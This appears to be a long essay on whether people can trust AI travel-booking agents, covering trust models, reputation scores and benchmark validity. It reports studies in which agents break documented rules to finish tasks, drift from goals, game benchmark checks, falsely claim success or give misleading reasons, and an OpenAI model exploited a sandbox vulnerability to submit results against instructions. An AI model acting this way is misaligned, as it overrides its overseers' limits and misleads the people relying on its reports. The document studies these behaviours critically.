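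Suppose an agent's trust in a hotel-booking service has been 0.3, then 0.8, then 0.9. An optimistic agent would base its estimate on the highest value, 0.9, and a pessimistic one on the lowest, 0.3. If the pessimist remembers only the last two values, its estimate rises to 0.8, although the service hasn't changed. Two agents can therefore derive different numbers from the same history, so anyone shown such a number needs to know how optimistic the agent is and how far back it remembers. Marsh, who wrote that he would "prefer to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise", expected people to dispute his choices.

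### Reputation as a running estimate

A reputation system collects the experience of many trustors and gives them all the same score. Jøsang, in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, says that such systems should let people assess a service before they decide to use it. They can also influence the service, since a seller who wants future customers has a reason to treat the present one well. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a system for electronic commerce named after the beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about an unknown success rate. The estimate it gives is:

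estimated chance of success = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The calculation starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the formula adds 1 to the successes and 2 to the total. An agent with 18 good bookings and 2 bad ones gets (18 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 0.86. An agent with no record gets 1/2, or 0.50. After a single good booking, an agent gets 2/3, or 0.67, whereas its plain success rate would be 100%. The estimate is easy to update. If the agent with 0.86 fails at its next booking, it drops to 19/23, or 0.83.

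The full distribution also shows how certain the estimate is. An agent with ten good and ten bad bookings and an agent nobody has used both get an estimate of 0.50, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 0.10 for the first and 0.29 for the second. The cardholder has learned that the first agent is mediocre, while the second might be excellent or terrible. Castelfranchi and Falcone's single degree of trust doesn't capture this difference.

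Unlike their model, the beta formula also shows how to calculate a number from experience, but it doesn't explain the failures behind that number. If one of the two bad bookings was a misread date and the other a deliberate detour to a sponsor's hotel, the score would still be 0.86. Separate records for different kinds of failure would help, but only with failures that customers notice. A traveller who never learns that a $91 fare existed may rate the $601 booking as a success.

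### When a record stops applying

An agent's past bookings are evidence about its next one only if the agent and the task are still much the same. Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, says that whenever his word processor is upgraded, his trust in many of its functions becomes tentative and sceptical. AI agents have more parts that can change. The developer may replace the language model, rewrite the prompt that instructs it, or connect a different payment tool, and can do all of this without renaming the product.

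Suppose the agent with 18 good bookings and 2 bad ones gets a new model, and from then on succeeds only half the time. After twenty more bookings, ten good and ten bad, its score is 29/42, or 0.69, although its success rate with the new model is 0.50. If the reputation system counts each booking from before the change as half a booking, the score is 0.63, which is still too high. Starting a new record after every update would give 0.50 here, but it would also discard useful evidence when an update only corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt.

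No general rule determines how much of an agent's old record should still count after a software change, because a small change can have a large effect on behaviour. A sensible minimum is to attach the record to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, and to test the agent again when any of them changes. The trips can change too, and twenty domestic bookings are little evidence of how the agent will handle a journey involving a visa and three time zones, even if the software is identical.

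### False identities and collusion

The formula assumes that the ratings are genuine and that each agent keeps one identity. Neither assumption is safe on an open market. An agent with 2 good bookings and 18 bad ones has a score of 0.14. If its operator registers it again under a new name, its score rises to 0.50. A system could give newcomers a lower starting score, but that would penalize honest new agents for other people's fraud.

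Inventing customers works even better. If the operator keeps the agent's name and adds 100 false customers who each report a good booking, the score becomes 103/122, or 0.84, nearly as high as the honest agent's 0.86. Operators can also praise one another's agents or agree to give a competitor bad ratings. Registration and a fee for every rated transaction make these tactics more expensive, but an operator may still find them worth the money.

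Real customers don't always rate honestly. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites a study of the auction site eBay, which found that ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated. Even when ratings are accurate, a seller can exploit a good record, for example by completing many small orders honestly before cheating on a large one.

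A careful cardholder who consults a forged record has good reason for her trust, but the trust is misplaced. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers would call such trust justified but not well-grounded. A registry that publishes scores for agents therefore has to give people some reason to believe both the ratings and the arithmetic that produces the scores.

### Trust in a stated contract

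Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in AI as the expectation that a system will keep a contract. The contract can cover any behaviour the user cares about and needn't be a legal document, but they insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system should state the contract. They call a system trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the system with respect to the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to its actions. The cardholder's contracts might be that the trip costs no more than €2,000, that her passport scan goes only to the consulate, and that the agent pays for nothing before she confirms.

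They show why the wording matters with a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the classifier is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others, a user can tell when to believe it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. In the same way, an agent that gets half of all trips right might be dependable for trips within one time zone. A contract limited to those trips would be more useful to the cardholder than the agent's overall accuracy.

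Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether trust in a contract is warranted. Researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse at keeping the contract, and then measure their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, the system's trustworthiness didn't cause it.

Warranted trust can come from the system's reasoning or from its observed behaviour. Trust from reasoning, which they call intrinsic, requires that the user understand how the system actually reaches its decisions and that this reasoning fit her idea of how such decisions should be made. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites studies. The patient needn't follow the studies, as long as she knows they are respectable and agree with what the doctor claims. A layperson who has no idea what good reasoning about the task would look like can't have intrinsic trust even in a simple program.

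Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a system's behaviour extrinsic. It is like trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the system's results in actual use, which a reputation score summarises, or its results on a test set of cases with known answers. Results in actual use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases turn up. A year of ordinary bookings may never include a dishonest hotel, while the designer of a test set can include twenty. Jacovi and colleagues state three assumptions behind such evidence: the data represent the situations that matter, those situations don't change much over time, and a good score implies that the system can keep the contract. They therefore describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation.

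Jacovi and colleagues' model comes closest to making measured properties a basis for trust. Mayer and colleagues' model requires the trustee to have goodwill and principles, which no test score can establish directly. The beta formula uses only measurements, but its estimate doesn't specify what the agent is supposed to do. Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness as a capability, so a test can provide evidence of it without settling whether the system has a mind. They also count trust as warranted only if the capability causes it, which connects the measurement to the trust.

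They can leave out willingness because they hold that AI has no real intent and that its capabilities are well defined. This is harder to accept for agents than for the systems in their 2021 examples, which included credit scoring and medical classification. An agent may be able to find the cheapest fare but recommend a more expensive one. For their model to cover this case, "capable of keeping the contract" has to mean that the agent does keep it under the conditions of use. That is a claim about disposition, and it needs different tests from a claim about skill. Their model also excludes trust in the developer, which they count as trust between people, so it can't be warranted or unwarranted in their sense.

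Some contracts are also hard to turn into measurements. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy together. "Act in my interest" is at least as hard to measure. The cardholder can check whether the agent stayed within €2,000, but she might struggle to say in advance how much extra walking she would accept for a cheaper hotel. The model works best for the parts of a task that she can specify, but an important reason to use an agent is to avoid specifying everything.

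The table compares the evidence that each model accepts and how each one deals with willingness.

| Model | What trust is | Evidence it accepts | Place of willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Willingness to be vulnerable to another party | Skill in the domain, consistency of words and actions, reports from others, treatment of the trustor | Benevolence and integrity give reasons for it |
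| Lee and See | Attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals | Results, how the system works, why its designers built it | Lies with the designers |
| Marsh | Judgement from experience, expressed as a number | Past behaviour of the other agent, adjusted for the situation | Not needed, since the trustee can be inanimate |
| Jøsang and Ismail | Estimated chance of a good result | Counts of good and bad results | No separate place in the score |
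| Jacovi and colleagues | Expectation that a system will keep a stated contract | Reasoning the user understands and accepts, expert opinion, results in use, test sets | Replaced by the capability to keep the contract |

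## Can an AI agent be willing and persistent?

Jacovi and colleagues leave out willingness because they ask only whether a system can keep its contract. The socio-cognitive model also requires the cardholder to believe that her agent intends to book the trip and that this intention will last, but a program built on a language model may have no intentions. Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on such a program but cannot trust it. Others accept talk of its intentions when this helps predict its behaviour, or look for a substitute for intentions in its function or in the people who built it.

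### Goodwill and responsibility

Annette Baier holds that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, or at least on their lack of ill will. Banu reports in *Whom Do We Trust?* that Baier objected to explanations of trust by self-interest because they leave out many cases in which one party must leave things to the discretion of a much more powerful one. An AI agent booking a trip also has discretion if the cardholder hasn't said whether she would leave at five in the morning to save €20. A friend who booked for her would think about how tired she would be, whereas the agent's choice comes from its training and instructions. On this view she can rely on the agent but can't trust it, because it has no goodwill towards her.

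Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, adds that AI has no emotions and that nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He allows that AI satisfies a purely rational account, on which trust is a prediction about the trustee's behaviour, but he classes this as reliance rather than trust. The point about responsibility is strong. If a human travel agent books the wrong week, the cardholder can blame him and ask him to make up for it, whereas a language model can produce an apology but loses nothing by doing so.

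One reply is that goodwill is too much to ask even of people. Banu cites philosophers who require only that the trustee has an interest in serving the trustor, or that he keeps his commitments whatever his motives. But it is as doubtful that an AI agent has interests or makes commitments as that it has goodwill. Banu herself thinks that separating trust from reliance adds little to our understanding of trust in real life, yet she requires a trustworthy person to be competent, predictable and responsive, meaning willing to meet this particular trustor's needs.

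Some of the philosophers Banu discusses hold that being trusted gives a trustworthy person a reason to do what they are trusted to do. In a relevant experiment, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*) gave agents computer-administration tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a documented rule, told them to finish, and had scripted users reply at checkpoints. When the user expressed trust and told the agent to keep going, three models broke the rule in 65.3% of runs, about as often as with no user (68.8%). When the user asked whether the agent was confident in its last action, and why, they broke it in 41.7%. So expressed trust didn't make the agents noticeably more careful. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the trusting user also said "just handle it", which some employees would take as permission to cut corners.

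If Baier and Ryan are right, the cardholder shouldn't feel betrayed by her agent or expect it to make amends. But she still has to decide whether to give it the card, and for that she needs to know how it is likely to behave.

### Intentions as a means of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that if treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does, then it has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and notices obvious threats. This test doesn't require anyone to look for goodwill inside the machine. The cardholder could correctly believe that her agent wants to keep the trip cheap, provided that this belief predicts,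 for example, that it will check a second airport without being told to.

The usual objection is that, by this standard, too many things have intentions. A thermostat could be said to "want" the room to be at 20 degrees, but the word adds nothing to a description of its switch. Defenders can answer that attributing an intention is only worthwhile if it predicts something a simpler description would miss, particularly in new circumstances. This makes the question partly experimental. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internal representations and tests whether its goal-directed behaviour carries over to changed environments and additional goals.

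Researchers can also try to measure willingness separately from competence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. The method infers these capabilities from small subtasks, then examines how fully the model uses them in a larger task. Suppose tests of single steps show that an agent can search airports, compare fares and read cancellation terms well enough that it should find the cheapest suitable trip 90 times in 100. If it finds that trip only 60 times, the gap suggests that it often doesn't use what it can do. But combining the steps may be a separate skill that single-step tests don't measure, in which case part of the gap would be due to a lack of competence.

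### Function in place of motive

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come from its function. Things without minds can fall short of such a standard. A heart ought to pump blood, and an alarm clock ought to ring when set. On this account, we can say that a booking agent ought to get the dates right without attributing motives to it. The account also helps explain why people want AI systems to be safe and explainable, since systems that fulfil their functions often have these properties.

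It is hard to say which function counts. If a developer built an agent to steer travellers towards expensive seats, the agent fulfils that function when it recommends the $601 fare. A defender of the account could answer that a travel assistant's function is to serve travellers, but would then need a way to choose between what the developer intended, what was advertised and what the cardholder had in mind. The underlying language model does not settle the choice, because one company may use it to write poems and another to book hotels.

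A contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense would settle the matter for a particular use. If the cardholder's contract requires the agent to recommend the cheapest suitable fare, the $601 recommendation breaks it, whatever the developer wanted.

### Trust in developers and deployers

Another possibility is that people who say they trust an agent actually trust the company that developed it and the company that deployed it, which set it up for customers and wrote its instructions. Customers can sue these companies, and the companies employ people who have intentions and can make promises. This would explain why someone whose agent books the wrong week complains to the company. It would also mean that facts about the company, such as whether it takes commission from hotels, are useful evidence when deciding whether to trust the agent.

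But an agent doesn't always do what its developer wants. Lee and colleagues recount an evaluation that OpenAI ran on one of its own models. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's documentation gave a public code-sharing site as the place to submit them. The model followed the documentation. Its closed environment blocked access to the site, so it found a vulnerability in that environment and used it to submit its results to the site.

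Trust in a developer therefore has to include the belief that the developer can control what it builds, and much of the evidence for that comes from the agent's behaviour. Several companies are often involved. One may have trained the model, another written its instructions and a third supplied the payment tool. The cardholder could have good reason to trust all three and still not know how the combined system will behave.

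### The socio-cognitive model without intentions

Castelfranchi and Falcone left an opening for trustees of this kind. Their 2000 paper says that the trustee is "not necessarily a cognitive agent", meaning one with beliefs and goals, and only with a cognitive trustee does disposition take the form of willingness. They attach the same condition to their formula, which splits "will do it" into intention and persistence on the grounds that the trustee is a cognitive agent. If it isn't, the calculation stops one step earlier:

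degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief in disposition

Three of the seven beliefs, willingness, persistence and self-confidence, no longer apply because they describe the trustee's mind. Dependence and fulfilment remain, but they concern the trustor's situation and the result, so trust in the agent itself consists only of beliefs about its competence and disposition. The 2000 paper doesn't develop this version, but it follows from the paper's definitions.

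The reduced model loses some of the detail that made the full model useful, because it combines intention and persistence into a single number, disposition. Agent A in the earlier example had an ability of 0.95, an intention of 0.90 and a persistence of 0.70, so its disposition is 0.90 × 0.70, or 0.63. An agent C with the same ability, an intention of 0.70 and a persistence of 0.90 would also have a disposition of 0.63, so the reduced model describes the two identically. In the full model, agent A tends to drop a trip halfway, while agent C more often sets out to do something other than what the cardholder needs, such as filling rooms at a sponsor's hotel. A report after every booking would help with agent A but might not help with agent C, which could book the sponsor's hotel and report it on time.

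Intentions also let people predict behaviour they have never observed. If a human travel agent intends to keep the cardholder's costs down, she can expect him to suggest a train when flights are expensive, even if he has only ever booked flights for her. If an AI agent has only dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, many good flight bookings are weaker evidence about trains, and she would need to see it deal with more kinds of trip. There would also be no basis for remedies that work through the trustee's mind, such as asking for a promise.

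The cardholder can recover part of what is missing without assuming that the agent has a mind. She can split disposition into two things that an observer could count:

disposition = chance that the agent starts the task as asked × chance that it then keeps to the task until it is finished

If an agent starts 90 of 100 trips as asked and keeps to 63 of those until they are finished, the result is 0.90 × 0.70, or 0.63 again. The second chance applies only to trips that the agent has started as asked, so the formula doesn't assume independence. It is a behavioural counterpart of persistence, and researchers can test it. (Some agent designs go further and store the current intention explicitly, where a developer can read it.)

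### Do agents keep to a goal?

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) devised an experiment that several later ones build on. They explicitly adopt Dennett's stance and make no claims about the agents' inner states. An agent manages a simulated investment fund with one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it receives news and emails that favour the other goal but never tell it to change goals. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measures how far this pressure lowers the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the score is 0.2.

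All four models drifted to some extent. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. A prompt that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift significantly. With that prompt, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

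Newer models did much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with a more explicit prompt and models from 2025. Every model showed practically no drift over the 30 steps, except the older GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and gave them its full record. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An agent might therefore stick to its own plan for a trip but continue the mistakes of another agent that had started the booking.

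In a related test, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Most of the newer models drifted little after the switch when they did the whole task themselves. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due, most recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable companies, but failed to sell the shares that the fund already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it could equally be a failure of competence, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Results also depended on the setting, as most agents recovered much better from another agent's drift when they had to order a queue of hospital patients. In both settings the agent chose between only two goals, one of them clearly correct, which is simpler than planning a trip.

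Castelfranchi and Falcone named conflict among the trustee's goals as a threat to persistence, and a study of programming agents found something similar. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a rule and then twelve programming requests in a row, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth request. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from a rule that protected privacy. An agent's persistence therefore seems to depend on the instruction, so a single figure for it would be misleading. A cardholder who has seen her agent keep strictly to a rule about passport data can't assume that it will keep as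 strictly to a rule about the budget.

### Too little persistence and too much

An agent can keep the right goal and still stop early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a fixed number of valid items, and a separate program checked the count. Each item was fairly easy, so that failures would mostly reflect a lack of persistence. Two commercial programming agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine tasks in each condition that required 100. Some agents in the study resubmitted items or claimed to have finished when they hadn't.

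Cai and colleagues also tried changing the software around the model. Agents completed none of the tasks made up of many small jobs, even when the software stopped them from finishing early. When it kept a list of pending and completed jobs and steered the agent back to the next one, success rose to between 25% and 50%. The agents had therefore probably lost track of the work rather than been unwilling to do it. But *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, reports that simple reminders can restart an action without getting the remaining work done in time.

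More persistence isn't always better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on shorter and longer examples of work. Longer examples helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from setbacks, but hurt performance on some simple ones. In one task, an agent often produced a working program, noticed a small formatting fault and then broke the program while trying to correct it. In another, the agent trained on longer examples succeeded in three of eight attempts, while the one trained on examples half as long succeeded in five. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but an AI agent booking travel might similarly cancel a good hotel because it is still looking for a better one.

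Lee and colleagues raised persistence by adding a line that told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and by repeating a similar message whenever it tried to stop. On their impossible tasks, this increased rule-breaking from 29.2% to 58.3% of runs across four models. The models themselves hadn't changed, so an agent's persistence can depend partly on its instructions, which a deployer can alter without telling the user. The experiment also shows why the cardholder shouldn't value persistence on its own. She wants an agent that keeps looking when the hotel is full, but not one that exceeds the budget to avoid reporting failure.

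### Mental words for behaviour

Words such as "goal", "willing" and "deceive" suggest more than these experiments establish. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems secretly scheme with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They warn that AI research could repeat the mistakes of that earlier work, which attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. In the counting tasks, for example, someone who watched an agent stop at item 70 might say that it had given up, when it may have lost count.

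One response is to define the words by behaviour. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) call an agent deceptive if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false, a definition that doesn't refer to intent. In their simulated company, agents had to justify their employees' preferences for certain work while keeping the true reason confidential. Of 135 agents that pursued the preference, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. Taraz and colleagues don't claim these were intentional lies, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

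This is more careful, but it still uses a word that is mental in ordinary speech, "attempts". Taraz and colleagues explain it as acting in a goal-directed way, which comes close to the intentional stance. For many purposes the behavioural definition is enough. If an agent often gives the cardholder false reasons for choosing a hotel, she should lower her belief in its disposition, whether or not it meant to mislead her. Not being able to prove intent matters more when she wants to predict what the agent will do in an untested situation. A person who lies about hotels to earn a commission will probably lie about flights for the same reason, but an agent may make false statements about hotels because of some detail in its instructions that doesn't apply to flights.

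### Understanding trust and deserving it

Two studies of how language models represent trust do not show that these models are willing or persistent. A system can represent willingness accurately without being willing, just as a confidence trickster may understand trust better than his victims do.

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, gave four models invented conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student, along with a definition of trust that drew on Castelfranchi and Falcone. The models had to describe each person's goals, judge the trust between them from willingness, competence and safety, and suggest how to improve it. The first author scored the answers from 0 to 3 by comparing them with her own. GPT-4o agreed with her on almost everything in the first conversation, although it also credited the professor with advice he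 hadn't given. This is modest evidence that the models can apply a supplied definition in a way that one reader finds sensible. The study didn't test how the models act towards people who depend on them. In another part, a model played a professor and planned how to win a student's trust, a skill that an untrustworthy agent could use just as well.

In the other study, *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of GPT-J-6B, an openly available language model. For each concept, such as willingness, they used 100 one-line stories in which one of two human colleagues shows it and 100 in which she shows the opposite. They recorded the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers for each story, averaged the lists within each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They then compared each concept's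 result with the result for trust, using a similarity measure that runs from −1 to 1. The concepts they associated with Castelfranchi's model had an average similarity to trust of 0.73, followed by Marsh's at 0.70. The concepts from Mayer and colleagues had the lowest average, 0.45, mainly because "risk" scored −0.85.

The ranking depends heavily on which concepts are assigned to which trust model. Debnath and colleagues listed "expectation", which scored only 0.22, under Marsh but not under Castelfranchi, although Castelfranchi and Falcone write that trust "mainly consists of beliefs, evaluations, and expectations". Adding it to Castelfranchi's list would lower that list's average to 0.68 and put Marsh first. The study also covers only one language model, GPT-J-6B. Even a secure ranking would concern how GPT-J-6B represents stories about trust between two people, so it couldn't show whether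 an agent built on it would keep looking for a room when the conference hotel was full.

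## What do benchmark scores show about competence?

Competence is the easiest of the socio-cognitive beliefs to test, because a tester can give an agent a task and check the result. Most published evidence of competence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that people use to compare systems. If an agent completes 90% of the tasks in an office-work benchmark, the cardholder would like to conclude that it can probably book her trip.

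That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The tasks must be a fair sample of office work, and the scoring rule must accept good work and reject bad work. The software around the model must support it as well in her travel app as it did in the test. The agent must be able to repeat its success, and her trip must resemble the tasks. Researchers have documented failures of each assumption.

### The sample of tasks

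A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers from 2018 to 2024, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Most of today's agent benchmarks appeared after the period the review covers.

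Benchmark designers often take tasks from whatever source is convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A model's score therefore doesn't predict its performance on larger numbers, which language models find hard. A travel benchmark made from one company's old bookings could similarly contain hundreds of simple return flights and nothing about visas.

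A model may also have seen the tasks before. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming agents, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, in which the agent receives a description of a fault and has to correct the code. Because the projects are public, developers can easily train a model on the corrections without meaning to. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original correction, or the exact wording of the description, for some problems, and Google's model did so when it received only a problem's identification number. Remembering these details does not help an agent book a trip that nobody has booked before. OpenAI does not say how much such memory raised any model's score.

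### The scoring rule

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets credit for a code fix only if it passes every automated test, and the agent never sees the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function name that the description never mentioned, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify.

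The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and these are likely to have more faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all of them were impossible, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to distinguish a very good agent from a perfect one. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that they were in its training data. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while remembered solutions raised them, and readers can't tell from a score of 80% how far the two errors cancelled out.

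OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company withdrew its recommendation. Scoring may be even harder outside programming. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which compares an answer with a single correct one. But a conference trip usually has many acceptable combinations of flights and hotels.

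### The harness

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and it can change the model's score by a large amount. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

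The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed its models to work. The two headline scores also used different reasoning-effort settings. With both at the maximum, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, against 35.2% in the Standard one.

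OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the Standard harness had lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this explanation.

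Both of Astra's scores are informative. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the software its developer intended for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, and The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did too. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement on 7.8%.

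The cardholder's travel app uses another harness. If the app's company saves money by deleting old messages, the agent may no longer have access to her budget halfway through a long flight search, even if the same model scored well in a different harness. So she needs to know which harness produced a score before she relies on it.

### What a pass can hide

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents deserved their benchmark scores. The researchers tested five agent configurations, which used the same harness with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Muse Spark 1.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each attempted 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 11 fields, including medicine and finance. A script compares each result with an expert's answer and records a pass, a partial success or a failure. The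 researchers then applied four checks.

The competence check consisted of rerunning the scoring script on the work each agent had saved, which was possible for 97 of the 108 tasks. On those 97, between two and nine of each agent's recorded passes turned out to be failures.

The reward-hacking check looks for passes that an agent got without doing the work. It traces each value in the answer to a command the agent ran or a source it read. If a correct value can't be traced this way, or the agent copied it from the prompt when it should have calculated it, the run can count as "gamed". A language model judged unclear cases, and a gamed verdict required a majority of three votes. Among recorded passes, gamed runs ranged from 1 in 22 for Claude Opus 5 to 10 in 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sediqin and colleagues reviewed all 63 gamed verdicts for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by hand and upheld every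 one. The check shows that a calculation is missing, but not whether the agent meant to cheat. It also misses most invented values that an agent passes through a script, so the true rates may be higher.

The deception check compared the agent's final message with the result of the repeated scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely claimed success on 55 of 97 tasks. In about half of these cases it overstated its results without an identifiable defect in the work, whereas the other agents' false claims mostly concealed a concrete defect. Whether or not such a message is a deliberate lie, a cardholder who relies on it could wrongly believe she has a hotel room.

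To check reliability, each agent attempted 50 of the tasks five times. Between 18% and 46% of these tasks did not stay in the same score band (pass, partial success or failure) across all five runs.

| Agent | Gamed runs (of 97) | False claims of success (of 97) | Tasks that changed score band (of 50) | Recorded passes that cleared all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 17 | 11 | 8 of 20 |
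| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 55 | 23 | 4 of 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 35 | 12 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 40 | 9 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 27 | 14 | 1 of 13 |

Among the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most consistent results, but often had no traceable calculation behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did the calculations but was the least consistent.

Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) on the repeated tasks cleared all four checks. Ten of the other 65 were on tasks that Sediqin and colleagues couldn't score again, and excluding those raises the share to 26%. An agent that passes a task four times in five also fails the reliability check, although most people would call it fairly competent. In one case the checks were too lenient. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed a task on the recorded run and then failed it five times in a row, but its pass counts among the 19 because the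 five failures were consistent.

The result doesn't depend entirely on a language model's judgments. The competence and reliability checks use fixed rules, and only 34 of the 84 passes cleared those two checks alone. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared all four checks. Gaming was rarer there, perhaps because the tasks mostly require working programs, so there are few answers to copy. Inconsistency was the main problem, with 68 of the 180 passes on tasks that changed band.

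### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row, if the runs are independent. A cardholder who uses it to plan five trips a year would then have about a 41% chance that at least one goes wrong.

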